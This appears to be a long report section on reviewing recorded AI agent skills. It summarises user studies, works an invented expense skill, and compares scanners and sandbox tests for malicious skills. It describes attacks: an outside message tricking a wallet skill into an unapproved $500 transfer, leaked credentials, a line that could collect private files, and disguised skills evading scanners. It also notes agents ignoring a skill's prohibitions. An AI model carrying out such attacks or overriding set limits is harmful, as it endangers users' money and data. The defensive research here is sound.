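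Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week completed the study. Each participant read a workplace scenario and the agent's prompt, watched the run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In some sessions they had only a chat view with the prompt, a progress checklist and the final output. In others they could also open the graph. Everyone did two or three tasks and tried both conditions, for a total of 46 sessions, half of them with the graph. The researchers replayed stored runs so that everyone who got the same task saw the same mistake.

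With the chat view alone, participants judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). With the graph, they did so in 15 of 23 (65%). The four tasks gave very different results:

| Task | What went wrong | Chat only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the articles meant for Slack with those meant for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
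| List books by genre | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the stored reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the mistake changed the graph's shape. In the book task, one participant noticed that two branches wrote to sheets when there should have been three. In the CV task, the graph added little because its boxes and lines were correct and the error was in one fact about one candidate. This suggests that a graph of the clerk's expense skill would make a missing receipt step fairly easy to spot, but would give almost no help in spotting a hotel bill filed under Travel, because a correct run would have the same boxes.

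The missing filter is the most worrying result. Four of the six people who had the graph missed the error, even though the graph had no line from the stored reviews to the step that should have used them. A missing line is easy to overlook, especially when the agent has visibly done the preparatory work. An agent that opens the travel policy and then ignores it would leave a similar gap in the graph.

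In the news and book tasks, the agent followed the prompt, but the prompt was wrong. The same thing happens when an agent follows a learned skill that misstates its author's intent. Participants caught the prompt errors in 5 of 12 sessions without the graph and 10 of 11 with it. They caught the agent's own mistakes in 2 of 11 sessions without the graph and 5 of 12 with it. There were only two tasks of each type, so the difference between the types may have more to do with the particular tasks than with the kind of error. Participants also had a written scenario to compare with the prompt, whereas the requirements for a recorded skill may exist only in the clerk's head.

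### What the successful reviewers did

Wu and colleagues also reviewed the screen recordings to see how people had reached their judgments. In ten sessions, participants looked only at the final output, and their judgment was right in one. One participant approved the CV screening because the folder held three CVs and the spreadsheet had three rows. The same person compared this to a bank statement, where people assume the summary is correct without checking each entry. Another didn't check the final sheet because it was long.

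Participants who looked only at the graph did no better (0 of 2). Those who looked at both the output and the graph, but didn't compare them with each other or with anything else, were right in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt or rerunning one step to see if the result matched, were right in 17 of 23.

People chose how to check, so part of this difference may arise because careful people are more likely both to compare sources and to spot errors. Nobody who had the graph relied on the output alone, but the number of sessions with real cross-checking rose only from 10 to 13. Cross-checking worked more often with the graph (11 of 13 sessions against 6 of 10), so the gain probably came more from better evidence to compare than from greater diligence.

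Reviewers could understand what the agent did and still misjudge whether it should have done it. With the graph, participants could name 94% of the agent's major steps, up from 78%, and correctly answered 82% of questions about how it had carried out the task, up from 57%, but they still misjudged about a third of the runs.

Reviewing a learned skill means comparing the SKILL.md text with whatever remains of the recording, the result of a run, and the clerk's own knowledge of the job. A reviewer who only reads the text and finds it sensible hasn't checked it against the other three.

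### How far the results carry over

The runs in Wu and colleagues' study came from written prompts, so no participant had to compare a procedure with a demonstration. Reviewing a new skill is harder because there is no run yet to turn into a graph. But it may be easier in another way, because the clerk has just done the task, while the participants were reading about someone else's.

Review also came after the run had ended. *ALLOY*'s users similarly noticed faults in an agent's behaviour only after a run, even though they had a graph to look at beforehand. Reviewing after a run is fine for a spreadsheet with a few surplus rows, but too late to stop an email or a payment. Requiring approval during the run can stop these in time, though people who have to approve too many steps may stop reading them.

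A more serious limitation is that every run contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers reject correct work, which would largely determine whether a clerk keeps reviewing. If 10 of 100 claims were wrong, then at the study's rates a clerk with only the chat view would miss about seven, and a clerk with the graph would miss three or four. If the clerk with the graph also rejected a fifth of the correct claims (an invented figure, since nobody measured it), they would send back 18 correct claims to catch six or seven wrong ones. Most people would soon become less suspicious and then catch fewer errors.

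The sample is also small, so although the graph probably helped, the size of its effect is uncertain. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people, the researchers estimate that the graph multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 14, but the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to about 100. The participants were 18 to 32 years old and had no personal stake in the tasks. The researchers had tuned and checked Trace2Flow on the same set of tasks, so its graphs may be less accurate on other tasks, and a reviewer who trusts an inaccurate graph could do worse than one who has no graph.

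After each review, participants had to complete a related task, such as screening the same candidates for a different job. In one condition they edited the graph, and in the other they wrote a new prompt and could refer to the old one. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Nine people preferred the graph, six preferred the prompt, and five said it depended. Several said they would use the graph for a small local change and the prompt for a broad one. Plain text may therefore be good enough for correcting a procedure, even if it is poor for finding the errors in it.

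### Corrections that don't help

Finding an error is only useful if the correction works. Kim, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* with 20 competitive soccer players who were not programmers. The steps are similar to those of the commercial recorders, although soccer is very different from expense claims. A person demonstrates something while talking, a model writes a procedure, and the person reviews it and asks for changes.

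Each player wore a mixed-reality headset and twice demonstrated a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate, while explaining it aloud. A model turned the recordings into a program. The player then examined the program as a flow chart and watched an avatar carry it out and explain its moves. Players could give feedback once on the flow chart and once on the avatar's performance, but most gave feedback only once in total.

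The first versions averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, on a scoring sheet that the players had seen before they started teaching. Feedback raised the average by about 7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.10), and increased the spread. Feedback had a clearer effect on structure. Each player drew a flow chart of what they had meant, and the share of it that also appeared in the program's chart rose by about 17 points among the 12 players in that comparison.

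An average gain with a wider spread means that feedback helped some programs a lot and others little or not at all. For 7 of the 20 players, neither score improved. In four of these cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't tell the player which condition it was. In two, the player wanted a curved run, which the system had no way to express. In two, the model had lost the context of the original lesson, because the researchers had left the first videos out of the repair request to save time. One player finished their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model took this as an instruction and cut the program short. (One player's case involved two of these causes.)

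The players' impressions were more positive. Eighteen of the 20 said the system was easy to correct. But when asked whether the result was accurate enough to teach someone else, they rated it 4.6 out of 7 on average after feedback, up from 3.5 before. Because the players scored the programs themselves and there was no comparison group without feedback, the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much feedback helps.

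The lost context matters for office recorders. When a clerk later asks for a fix to a skill recorded with Claude, the model has to work from the text, the screenshots and whatever the clerk remembers to repeat. It is therefore better to make corrections soon after recording, and to reread the whole file after each change, since the model may have altered lines that nobody mentioned.

Kim and colleagues also found that the model followed the players' words better than their movements. One player stayed close to a teammate while moving to the side of the field but mentioned only the side, so the program allowed the avatar to go anywhere on that side, even far from the teammate. Of the ten players whose programs scored above 80% on at least one of the two measures, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently. This is only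 a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to explain more or less, but it fits the earlier argument that a clerk should say why they approve an invoice and when they wouldn't.

### A worked review

In this invented example, the clerk records another train-ticket claim, this time for a €62 trip to see a client, and the recorder drafts the skill below. The skill's faults are all unintentional.

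```
Description: Files expense claims on the company's expense site.

1. Open the expense site and start a claim with the receipt's date.
2. Choose Travel.
3. Enter the total from the receipt. If it is over €50, add a note
   with the reason for the trip.
4. Enter cost centre 4410.
5. Attach the newest file in the Downloads folder.
6. If a warning appears, click Continue.
7. Submit the claim to J. Ortiz.
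8. If the claim is not in the Submitted list, repeat from step 1.

Repayments go to the account ending 3391.
```

The skill reads well, and most people would save it. The quickest way to find invented conditions is to look for the word "if" and ask which moment in the recording supports the condition. Line 3 has a limit of €50, but the recording contains only one amount and one note, so the clerk's actions don't show a limit. The line is right if a screenshot shows "Note required above €50" beside the field. Otherwise, the model made the limit up. In this case, the clerk added the note because the trip was on a Sunday and Ortiz always asks about weekends.

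Line 6 has the same problem, with worse consequences. The clerk clicked through one warning that the receipt was more than 30 days old, but an agent following the skill would click through every warning, including a warning that somebody has already claimed for the receipt.

For each fixed value, the clerk can ask whether it would be the same for the next receipt and whether it would be the same for a colleague. "Travel" can change from one receipt to the next. The cost centre is the same for all the clerk's receipts but not for a colleague's, so it can stay fixed as long as nobody else uses the skill. Ortiz, the clerk's manager, is the right value for most of the year, but not in August, when Ortiz is on leave. All three values look equally permanent in the text, and only the clerk can tell which will change and when.

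The problem in line 5 is less obvious because the line contains no fixed value. The model correctly avoided copying the receipt's file name, but replaced it with a rule that happened to be true that day. If the clerk downloads a payslip after the next receipt, the agent will attach the payslip to the claim. A reviewer who reads the line carefully can see the risk, but the recording wouldn't help them correct it, because the receipt was the newest file at the time.

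The skill also needs to specify when the agent should stop. Line 8 is a completion check, which *Work2Skill* lists among the things a skill should capture, and it is better than ending at Submit. But if the site takes a minute to update its list, the agent will file the same claim again, perhaps more than once. Telling it only to wait until the claim appears would replace this fault with the one in Kim and colleagues' soccer programs, which waited for something that never happened. The line needs a time limit, after which the agent should hand the problem to a person.

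One fault isn't visible in the text at all. Before submitting, the clerk reopened the receipt and compared the total. The model left this out, presumably because it looked like an idle click. The clerk will notice only by going through the screenshots or by thinking back over what they did. The corrected skill might read:

```
Description: Files the clerk's own expense claims on the company's
expense site.

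1. Open the expense site and start a claim with the receipt's date.
2. Choose the category that fits the expense. If two fit, ask.
3. Enter the total from the receipt. If the trip was at a weekend,
   add a note with the reason.
4. Enter cost centre 4410.
5. Attach the receipt supplied with the request. If there is none,
   stop and ask.
6. If a warning says the receipt is over 30 days old, click Continue.
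   At any other warning, stop and ask.
7. Compare the date and total with the receipt. If they differ, stop
   and ask. Otherwise submit the claim to J. Ortiz, or to the approver
   named in the request.
8. Submit only once. If the claim is not in the Submitted list after
   five minutes, tell the user.
```

The new version is longer and involves more questions, which may annoy the clerk. The executor must still make judgments in lines 2 and 3, such as whether a Friday night train counts as a weekend trip. But anyone who knows the job can now read each line and say whether it is right.

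A reviewer who had downloaded the original draft from a stranger should be more suspicious of line 5. "The newest file in the Downloads folder" is a clumsy guess in the clerk's own recording, but in a stranger's skill it could be a way to collect private documents, particularly if the site belongs to someone the reviewer doesn't know. The reviewer can't rely on the author's explanation, so the sensible response is to remove the line or reject the skill. Neither study tested whether people can spot deliberately disguised instructions.

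The last line of the draft, about the bank account, is unnecessary because the site already has the clerk's details. The model copied part of them because they were on the screen. The clerk should delete the line before sharing the skill, but the details will still be in the recording. Anthropic warns that its recorder captures everything on the screen during the session, and the screenshots stay until the user deletes the task. Microsoft's app can mask secrets it detects in the data it sends to the AI provider, but this doesn't change the recording saved on the computer, and the files the app exports for debugging also include private data. Deleting the recording is the only thorough solution, but the clerk should finish the review first because the screenshots are the only evidence of whether the €50 limit was real.

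## Automated inspection of a skill before it runs

Software can check a skill before it touches a real account. Static inspection examines a skill's files without running them, and most available tools use it to look for malicious packages on public marketplaces. Judging these tools requires both their recall, which is the share of harmful skills they catch, and their false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless skills they wrongly flag. Recall alone is not enough because a tool that flags every skill has perfect recall.

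### Rules for patterns and data flow

The simplest tools search for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. A match proves only that the text is there. Data-flow rules follow a value through a script and can detect, for example, that a password read in one line reaches a command that sends data over the internet.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to look for exposed passwords and access keys in 17,022 public skills. A keyword search alone would flag every skill that tells the user to get a key. They therefore kept a match in prose only if the surrounding three sentences also contained a verb such as "send" or "store", or wording typical of manipulation. In scripts, they ignored comments and placeholders, then checked whether the code passed the secret to a function that transmits,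 logs or saves data. These steps reduced 8,679 skills with a keyword to 3,156 candidates. After test runs and manual review, 520 remained, of which 437 came from careless developers and 83 from malicious ones. Rules can therefore catch honest mistakes that have a recognisable form.

A mistake about what somebody intended usually has no recurring pattern in the code that a rule could match. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports this limit for the software that runs agents. Rules reliably found bugs with a recurring pattern, but did poorly when correctness depended on an intended access policy. "Choose Travel" is also a fault that depends on intent.

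Rules also have little to match when a skill is mostly prose, as recorded skills often are. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. On one set of skills, with attacks written in ordinary language instead of code, the rule-only versions of Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills.

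Broader rules catch more malicious skills but also raise more false alarms. Across all the skills in the test, the ClawHub marketplace's own rules flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. A community tool called skillscan-security caught 85.1% of the malicious skills but also flagged 50.4% of the harmless ones. *SkillGate* (2026) attributes such false alarms to harmless text that contains security vocabulary. A sensible response is to treat a match as a lead to investigate. The scanner in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) started with 115,209 rules, dropped about half as duplicates or unusable, and passes any matches to a model to weigh as evidence.

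### A model that reads the whole package

A language model can consider whether an action fits the skill's purpose. Reading the user's mail password makes sense for an email skill but not for a currency converter. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding a model to Cisco's scanner raised its recall from 36.1% to between 88.1% and 95.1%, depending on the model. The false-positive rate also rose, from 12.0% to about 17%, and couldn't have fallen because Cisco's design lets the model add findings but not remove them. NVIDIA's SkillSpector lets the model dismiss findings, and its false-positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with one model but rose to 22.2% with another.

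The model needs the scripts and reference files as well as SKILL.md. In *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B gave the right overall label to 64% of packages when given only SKILL.md and to 79% when given the whole package.

The best scanner in Yang and colleagues' comparison was Skill Vetter, which is itself a skill, a written checklist that a coding agent follows as it reads another skill's files. Like the clerk's expense skill, it gives different results with different executors. With Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught 94.6% of malicious skills and flagged 30.8% of harmless ones.

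The researchers found that, across all the scanners, the most common cause of false alarms was ordinary use of passwords, settings or local files. One skill, which makes phone calls for the user, was blocked for sending its access key to the company that had issued it. When the model-based scanners missed an attack, they had usually found the malicious content but underestimated its severity or dismissed it. Both problems are partly fixable. After the researchers rewrote Skill Vetter's instructions, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer attacks.

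Model-based verdicts can change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.6 to run each scanner three times on 129 skills from real marketplaces. Skill Vetter's verdict changed on a third of them, and that of Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on 64%. Verdicts varied much less on skills that researchers had built for testing, in which attacks look less like normal behaviour. One clean report on a doubtful skill is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and repeating the scan takes little effort.

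### Semia's logical rules

*Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role, which is to translate the skill into a list of facts. Fixed rules then determine whether those facts indicate a risk. The rules are written in Datalog, a programming language for deriving new facts from known ones.

One of their examples is a real skill that lets an agent send money from a digital wallet. Its text requires a person's approval for payments to outside wallets but lets agents pay each other instantly. An attacker could send the agent a message asking it to transfer $500 to "my agent account", and the exemption would seem to apply. Semia's translation contains a fact that an outside message can start the action and another that the action signs a transaction, but no fact that a person must approve it. A simplified version of the relevant rule is:

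```
missing_approval(Action, Step) :-
    contains(Action, Step),
    high_risk(Step),
    not human_approval(Action).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", so the rule reports any action that contains a high-risk step and doesn't require human approval. Semia has eleven rules. Some track secrets or untrusted data from step to step, and one compares claims such as "read-only" with what the skill does. The same facts always produce the same findings, and each finding includes the chain of facts that produced it, so a reviewer can check it.

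A finding is only as good as the translation. Semia first checks that the facts fit together, for example that every value a step uses comes from somewhere. It then turns the facts back into English and measures how much of the original is missing:

distance = 1 − (parts of the skill covered ÷ parts in the skill)

The parts are paragraphs, lists and settings. If the distance is too large, the model tries again, for up to five rounds. This guards well against omissions but less well against misreadings, because a translation can cover a paragraph and still be wrong.

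Wen and colleagues tested Semia on 541 public skills that two of them had labelled by hand. It caught 97.7% of the 301 risky skills and flagged 54 of the 240 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 22.5%. ClawHub's own scanner caught 52.6% of the risky skills it had scanned. Semia's F1 score, which combines the share of risky skills caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 90.6%. The model Semia uses scored 70.7% when it judged the skills directly.

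"Risky" seldom meant malicious in these results, since 278 of the 301 risky skills had a high-risk step without human approval. The labels also followed Semia's own eleven categories, which probably favours Semia. Better evidence is that Semia led the researchers to 17 serious, exploitable flaws in published skills. The marketplace's maintainers confirmed these flaws, which its scanner had missed.

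A clean result from Semia means that the translated facts contain no path that its rules forbid. The executor may still skip an approval step written in the skill, since agents sometimes ignore a skill's prohibitions. Semia's list of high-risk actions is also narrow for office work. It covers running programs, evaluating code, writing to a blockchain and creating cryptographic signatures. Submitting an expense claim on a website would probably count as ordinary network use, so the missing-approval rule would not report it.

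### Commands that aren't in the file

All three methods depend on a skill's files being a reasonable guide to what the agent will do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) tests this by comparing the commands written in 40 skills with the commands Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following those skills. Of the 93 commands issued, only 3 matched the text exactly, 56 recombined elements from the document, and 34 were of a type that didn't appear in it. The sample was deliberately narrow, so these proportions may not be typical.

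Many of the differences are probably harmless, since an agent has to adapt commands to the job, but they still limit what a scan can show. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports a related limit. Scanning the documents of 145 real skills turned up genuine writing problems but couldn't show whether an agent would open the right skill, use its scripts correctly or understand their output.

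### Why 26.1% and 157 can both be right

Two widely quoted figures give very different impressions of how safe public skills are. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%, were malicious. The teams share several members and collected their skills from the same two marketplaces, a month apart.

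The two figures differ mainly because of what was counted. The 26.1% figure covers skills with any vulnerability, which could be malicious code, careless code or a pattern that might enable harm even if nobody meant it to. A skill could qualify by not fixing the version of an outside library it used, because a later version might be malicious. The other figure includes only skills that showed signs of deliberate abuse.

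The standard of proof also differed. The 26.1% figure comes from a scanner that used rules and small classifiers to select 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then confirmed 8,126 of them, but nobody ran the skills. On 200 skills that researchers labelled by hand, the scanner caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of its flags were correct. The researchers estimated that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable. The other team reached its count of 157 by first running 4,287 suspicious skills in isolation. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers reviewed each one to judge whether the abuse was intentional.

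The figure of 157 could be too low or too high. Many of the unconfirmed candidates contained code that didn't activate within the 60-second limit on each run, so some attacks may have gone undetected. But when Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious and judged 34 to be harmless, with the rest risky or unclear. The marketplaces, however, removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of the original team's report.

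As rough estimates, 26.1% of public skills deserve a closer look from an auditor, and 0.16% are known attacks. Neither figure estimates how often a recorded skill fails to match what its author intended.

### How public scanners compare

In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) compared seven configurations of three public scanners. They had built a competing tool that runs skills in a sandbox, so they had an interest in showing the weaknesses of scanners that only read files. The table gives recall on each benchmark, followed by the false-positive rate where the benchmark includes harmless skills, all as percentages.

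| Scanner | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, rules only | 6.00 | 82.13 / 28.36 | 47.21 / 20.70 |
| SkillSpector with a model | 10.00 | 91.15 / 45.22 | 53.25 / 20.88 |
| Cisco, default rules | 2.50 | 79.13 / 30.49 | 44.68 / 13.08 |
| Cisco, with data-flow rules | 5.00 | 81.15 / 37.13 | 51.75 / 18.20 |
| Cisco with a model | 5.00 | 97.03 / 53.68 | 96.15 / 38.78 |
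| Skill Vetter in Hermes | 86.50 | 96.96 / 42.85 | 97.62 / 9.15 |
| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 89.00 | 97.52 / 49.48 | 98.73 / 3.88 |

On SkillTrustBench, Cisco's scanner with a model caught 97.03% of harmful skills but flagged 53.68% of harmless ones. On HarmfulSkillBench, the same configuration caught 5% of harmful skills. The benchmarks probably differ in what they count as harmful, so a vendor can make a scanner look effective or ineffective by choosing which one to quote.

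The false-positive rates may also depend heavily on the model. On 150 harmless skills from SkillTrustBench, Yang and colleagues found that Skill Vetter flagged about 4% when run on Qwen3.6 and 35% when run on GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues' figures of 43% and 49% for the same scanner therefore can't be attributed to its checklist alone.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on skills from sources that its trained classifier hadn't seen, and none combined high recall with few false alarms. The rule-based versions of Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector flagged about 1% or less of harmless skills but caught only 2.5% and 0% of malicious ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. SkillFortify, described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), caught 25.3% of malicious skills and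 flagged 49.9% of harmless ones. It uses formal rules to infer what a skill can do, but some of these are crude, such as treating any web address as a sign of network access. Formal methods can therefore give inaccurate results when the inference behind them is crude.

Detection generally gets worse when attackers disguise their packages.

### What a flag is worth

Malicious skills are rare, so even a scanner with high recall produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace has 98,380 skills, of which 157 are malicious, and uses a scanner that performs as Cisco's did on SkillTrustBench:

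malicious skills flagged: 157 × 0.9703 ≈ 152

harmless skills flagged: 98,223 × 0.5368 ≈ 52,726

share of flags that are malicious: 152 ÷ (152 + 52,726) ≈ 1 in 350

At five minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take one person more than two years of full-time work. A clean result is more informative than a flag. Of the roughly 45,500 skills that passed the scan, about 5 would be malicious, or roughly 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 627 before the scan. This assumes that attackers haven't adapted to the scanner.

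The benchmark's harmless skills may look more suspicious than ordinary ones, which would make the calculation too pessimistic. But warning rates are also very high in real marketplaces. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on about 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them.

With Skill Vetter's best results in Yang and colleagues' tests (93.0% recall and 6.3% false positives), about 1 in 43 flagged skills would be malicious. For half the flagged skills to be malicious at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.15%, far below that of any high-recall scanner in these tests.

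The share of malicious skills also varies. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software security community, describes a campaign in early 2026 that put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub from 12 accounts. If malicious skills were ten times as common as in the calculation, about 1 in 35 of the Cisco scanner's flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to inspect a skill, and a much stronger one during a known campaign, but it is seldom enough to conclude that the skill is malicious.

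### Scanning a skill you recorded yourself

The clerk isn't trying to harm themselves, so nearly every warning that their own recorded skill is malicious will be a false alarm. The main exception is malicious text from a web page or document that got into the recording and from there into the skill.

Scanning is more useful for finding what the recorder captured by accident. Checks like those of Chen and colleagues can find many passwords and access keys, and simple patterns can find email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. A tool could also list every fixed name and recipient for the clerk to confirm. In the draft from the worked review, the list might include J. Ortiz, cost centre 4410 and the bank account ending 3391.

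Such a scan should run before the skill is shared. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed exposed credentials from 107 original projects, copies of the credentials remained in more than 50 independent versions. A clerk who deletes a password from a shared skill should also change the password, because other copies of the skill may still contain it.

It is harder to decide whether personal data belongs in a skill than to detect it. *SkillPrivus* (2026) describes a tool that checks skills for flows of personal data and reports possible violations with evidence, but leaves the reader to decide whether they are violations. This caution is reasonable because three people who judged 311 such flows agreed only modestly (0.346, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

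None of these methods is good at finding a wrong rule, such as the draft's invented €50 limit for adding a note. The line contains no suspicious pattern. Semia's vocabulary describes actions, data and approvals, and can't express that the rule should have been about weekends. A model reading the whole skill is most likely to catch rules that would be bad for everyone and miss those that are wrong only for this clerk. It would probably accept the €50 limit, since many companies have such limits, but it might well question the instruction to click Continue at any warning, which would be unwise in almost any office.

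A scanner usually also lacks the recording. *Work2Skill*'s writing policy puts everything essential into SKILL.md, so a scanner can read the same instructions as the executor, but it can't search the recording for evidence of the €50 limit. A model with both the skill and the screenshots could at least ask the clerk about conditions that the screenshots don't support.

No published study appears to have tested a scanner on skills recorded from human demonstrations. In related work, *SkillHarness* (2026) measures unsafe behaviour in skills that web agents learned. Its results suggest that setting safety limits while a skill is being learned works better than filtering afterwards. That finding is useful to people who design recorders, but the clerk can't use it to judge whether a scan would catch a misread rule.

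Honest errors are much more common than attacks, so a scanner for them would have a larger share of correct flags than an equally accurate malware scanner. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 recorded skills contain a wrong rule, and a scanner catches half of them while flagging a fifth of the sound ones. It would flag 15 faulty skills and 14 sound ones, so about half its flags would be correct. A real scanner's rates would depend largely on whether it had access to information about what the clerk meant.

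## Test runs in a sandbox

A scan covers only a skill's files, but what the agent does also depends on the executor, the tools and the inputs. A reviewer can observe the agent's behaviour by running the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real files or accounts. The clerk could give the agent an invented receipt and a copy of the expense site, then check the claim it files.

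A test run can make theft or damage obvious to almost any reviewer, but only someone who knows what the clerk wanted can tell whether filing a hotel bill under Travel is an error.

### Four runs of one task

SkillSentry, a tool built by Li and colleagues, checks for harm by running the same task with and without the skill. It first uses the skill's description, the user's inputs and any company policy to work out what the advertised task requires, then lists the permitted resources and actions in a capability contract. For an expense skill, the contract would include reading the receipt and submitting a claim on the expense site. A skill can't widen its contract by requesting more access, because the contract includes only what the task needs.

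A model then reads all the skill's files and looks for anything that might go beyond the contract. For each suspicion, it writes a test plan that lists the possible trigger, the expected action, why that action might be excessive, and the evidence that would show it had happened. A separate review discards any plan that the files don't support.

Next, SkillSentry simulates two environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task needs. The other, called a honey world, also contains a decoy, which is the smallest addition that could trigger the suspected behaviour. If a run shows that the behaviour depends on a further condition, the next test adds that condition.

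Suppose a stranger has published the draft from the worked review, in which line 5 tells the agent to attach the newest file in the Downloads folder. The test request is to file a claim for the hotel receipt in that folder, and the decoy is a fake payslip with a later date. The four runs would probably end like this:

| Downloads folder | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt only | Attaches the receipt | Attaches the receipt |
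| Receipt and a newer payslip | Attaches the receipt | Attaches the payslip |

Without the skill, the agent attaches the receipt even when the payslip is there, so the agent's own habits don't explain the error. The skill causes it, but only when a newer file is present. Testing only in the ordinary environment would therefore miss the error.

SkillSentry reports such a difference only after further checks. A tool's result or a changed file must show that the agent completed the action. A failed command or the agent's own account isn't enough. The skill's files must also explain the action, and the task must not need it. Here the payslip is on the claim, line 5 explains why, and no expense claim needs a payslip, so the verdict would be "unsafe". If every required test finishes without such an effect, the verdict is "no verified violation". If a run never reaches the behaviour under test,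 the verdict is "unresolved", which is sensible because that run can't show whether the skill is safe.

The same four runs could expose line 5 in the clerk's own skill, where it is an honest error, because leaking a payslip is harmful whatever the motive. They would not expose "Choose Travel". SkillSentry might detect that the agent files a hotel bill under Accommodation without the skill and under Travel with it, but the contract allows both because choosing a category is part of filing a claim.

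One of Li and colleagues' real cases is a package called Oura Briefing. Its documentation says that it deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. Skill Vetter accepted this claim, but the script contains no confirmation check. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task with the skill on and off, without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was on, and a repeat gave the same result.

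### How much the runs add to reading

Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which they calculate from recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the SkillTrustBench benchmark, SkillSentry caught 96.12% of harmful skills and flagged 4.15% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 96.08%. The best competing scanner had an F1 of 90.14%. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter, running in the OpenClaw agent, scored higher than SkillSentry (97.44% against 96.43%). It caught more of the harmful skills but also flagged slightly more of the harmless ones. A model that reads the files carefully can therefore do about as well as test runs when attackers haven't disguised their packages.

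A poor scanner can get a high F1 when most of the skills in a benchmark are harmful. The other scanners' results imply that about 70% of SkillTrustBench's skills are harmful, so a tool that flagged everything would score about 83%. But SkillSentry's figures for that benchmark imply a share of about 50%. The researchers may have left out skills with unresolved verdicts or used a different subset. Either way, the comparison isn't accurate to two decimal places. SkillSentry's F1 on this benchmark also ranged from 81.82% to 96.08%, depending on the model it used.

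Test runs are most useful against disguised skills, because an attacker can change how a theft looks in the code but still has to send the file off the computer. Li and colleagues tried four ways of rewriting or rearranging a harmful skill without changing what it does. Skill Vetter caught 0% to 22% of the disguised skills, while SkillSentry caught 76% to 100%.

Running a skill without a plan is a poor way to detect malicious behaviour. When the researchers removed the step that reads the files for suspicious behaviour, SkillSentry's recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely met the hidden conditions that trigger an attack. These figures probably come from small samples, since most percentages in that experiment are multiples of four, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The full procedure took about two minutes and 188,000 input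 tokens per skill in a sample of 200 skills, which is reasonable for a company vetting a stranger's package.

A sandbox can also make a dangerous skill look safe. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes an update skill that tried to download and install unrelated software. The agent complied, and the attempts failed only because of how the sandbox happened to be configured. For example, it asked for an administrator's password.

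The sandbox in *The Devil Wears Markdown* deliberately blocks dangerous actions and keeps the attempts as evidence. It doesn't treat an agent's claim that it refused an action as proof. SkillSentry ignores failed attempts by checking for completed effects. When Li and colleagues removed that check, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.24% to 34.09%. Ignoring failures is reasonable if the sandbox lets harmful actions succeed against decoys, but if it blocks them, a reviewer should read the log of attempts.

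### Tests drawn from the skill's own text

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, a tool that tests whether a skill is useful as well as whether it is safe. A model reads SKILL.md, extracts what the skill is supposed to do, and writes three test tasks with a checklist for each. An agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without. The agent sees only the goal, so the task doesn't give away the procedure, and another model marks both results against the checklist. The skill's benefit is:

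gain = (items passed with the skill − items passed without it) ÷ items on the checklist

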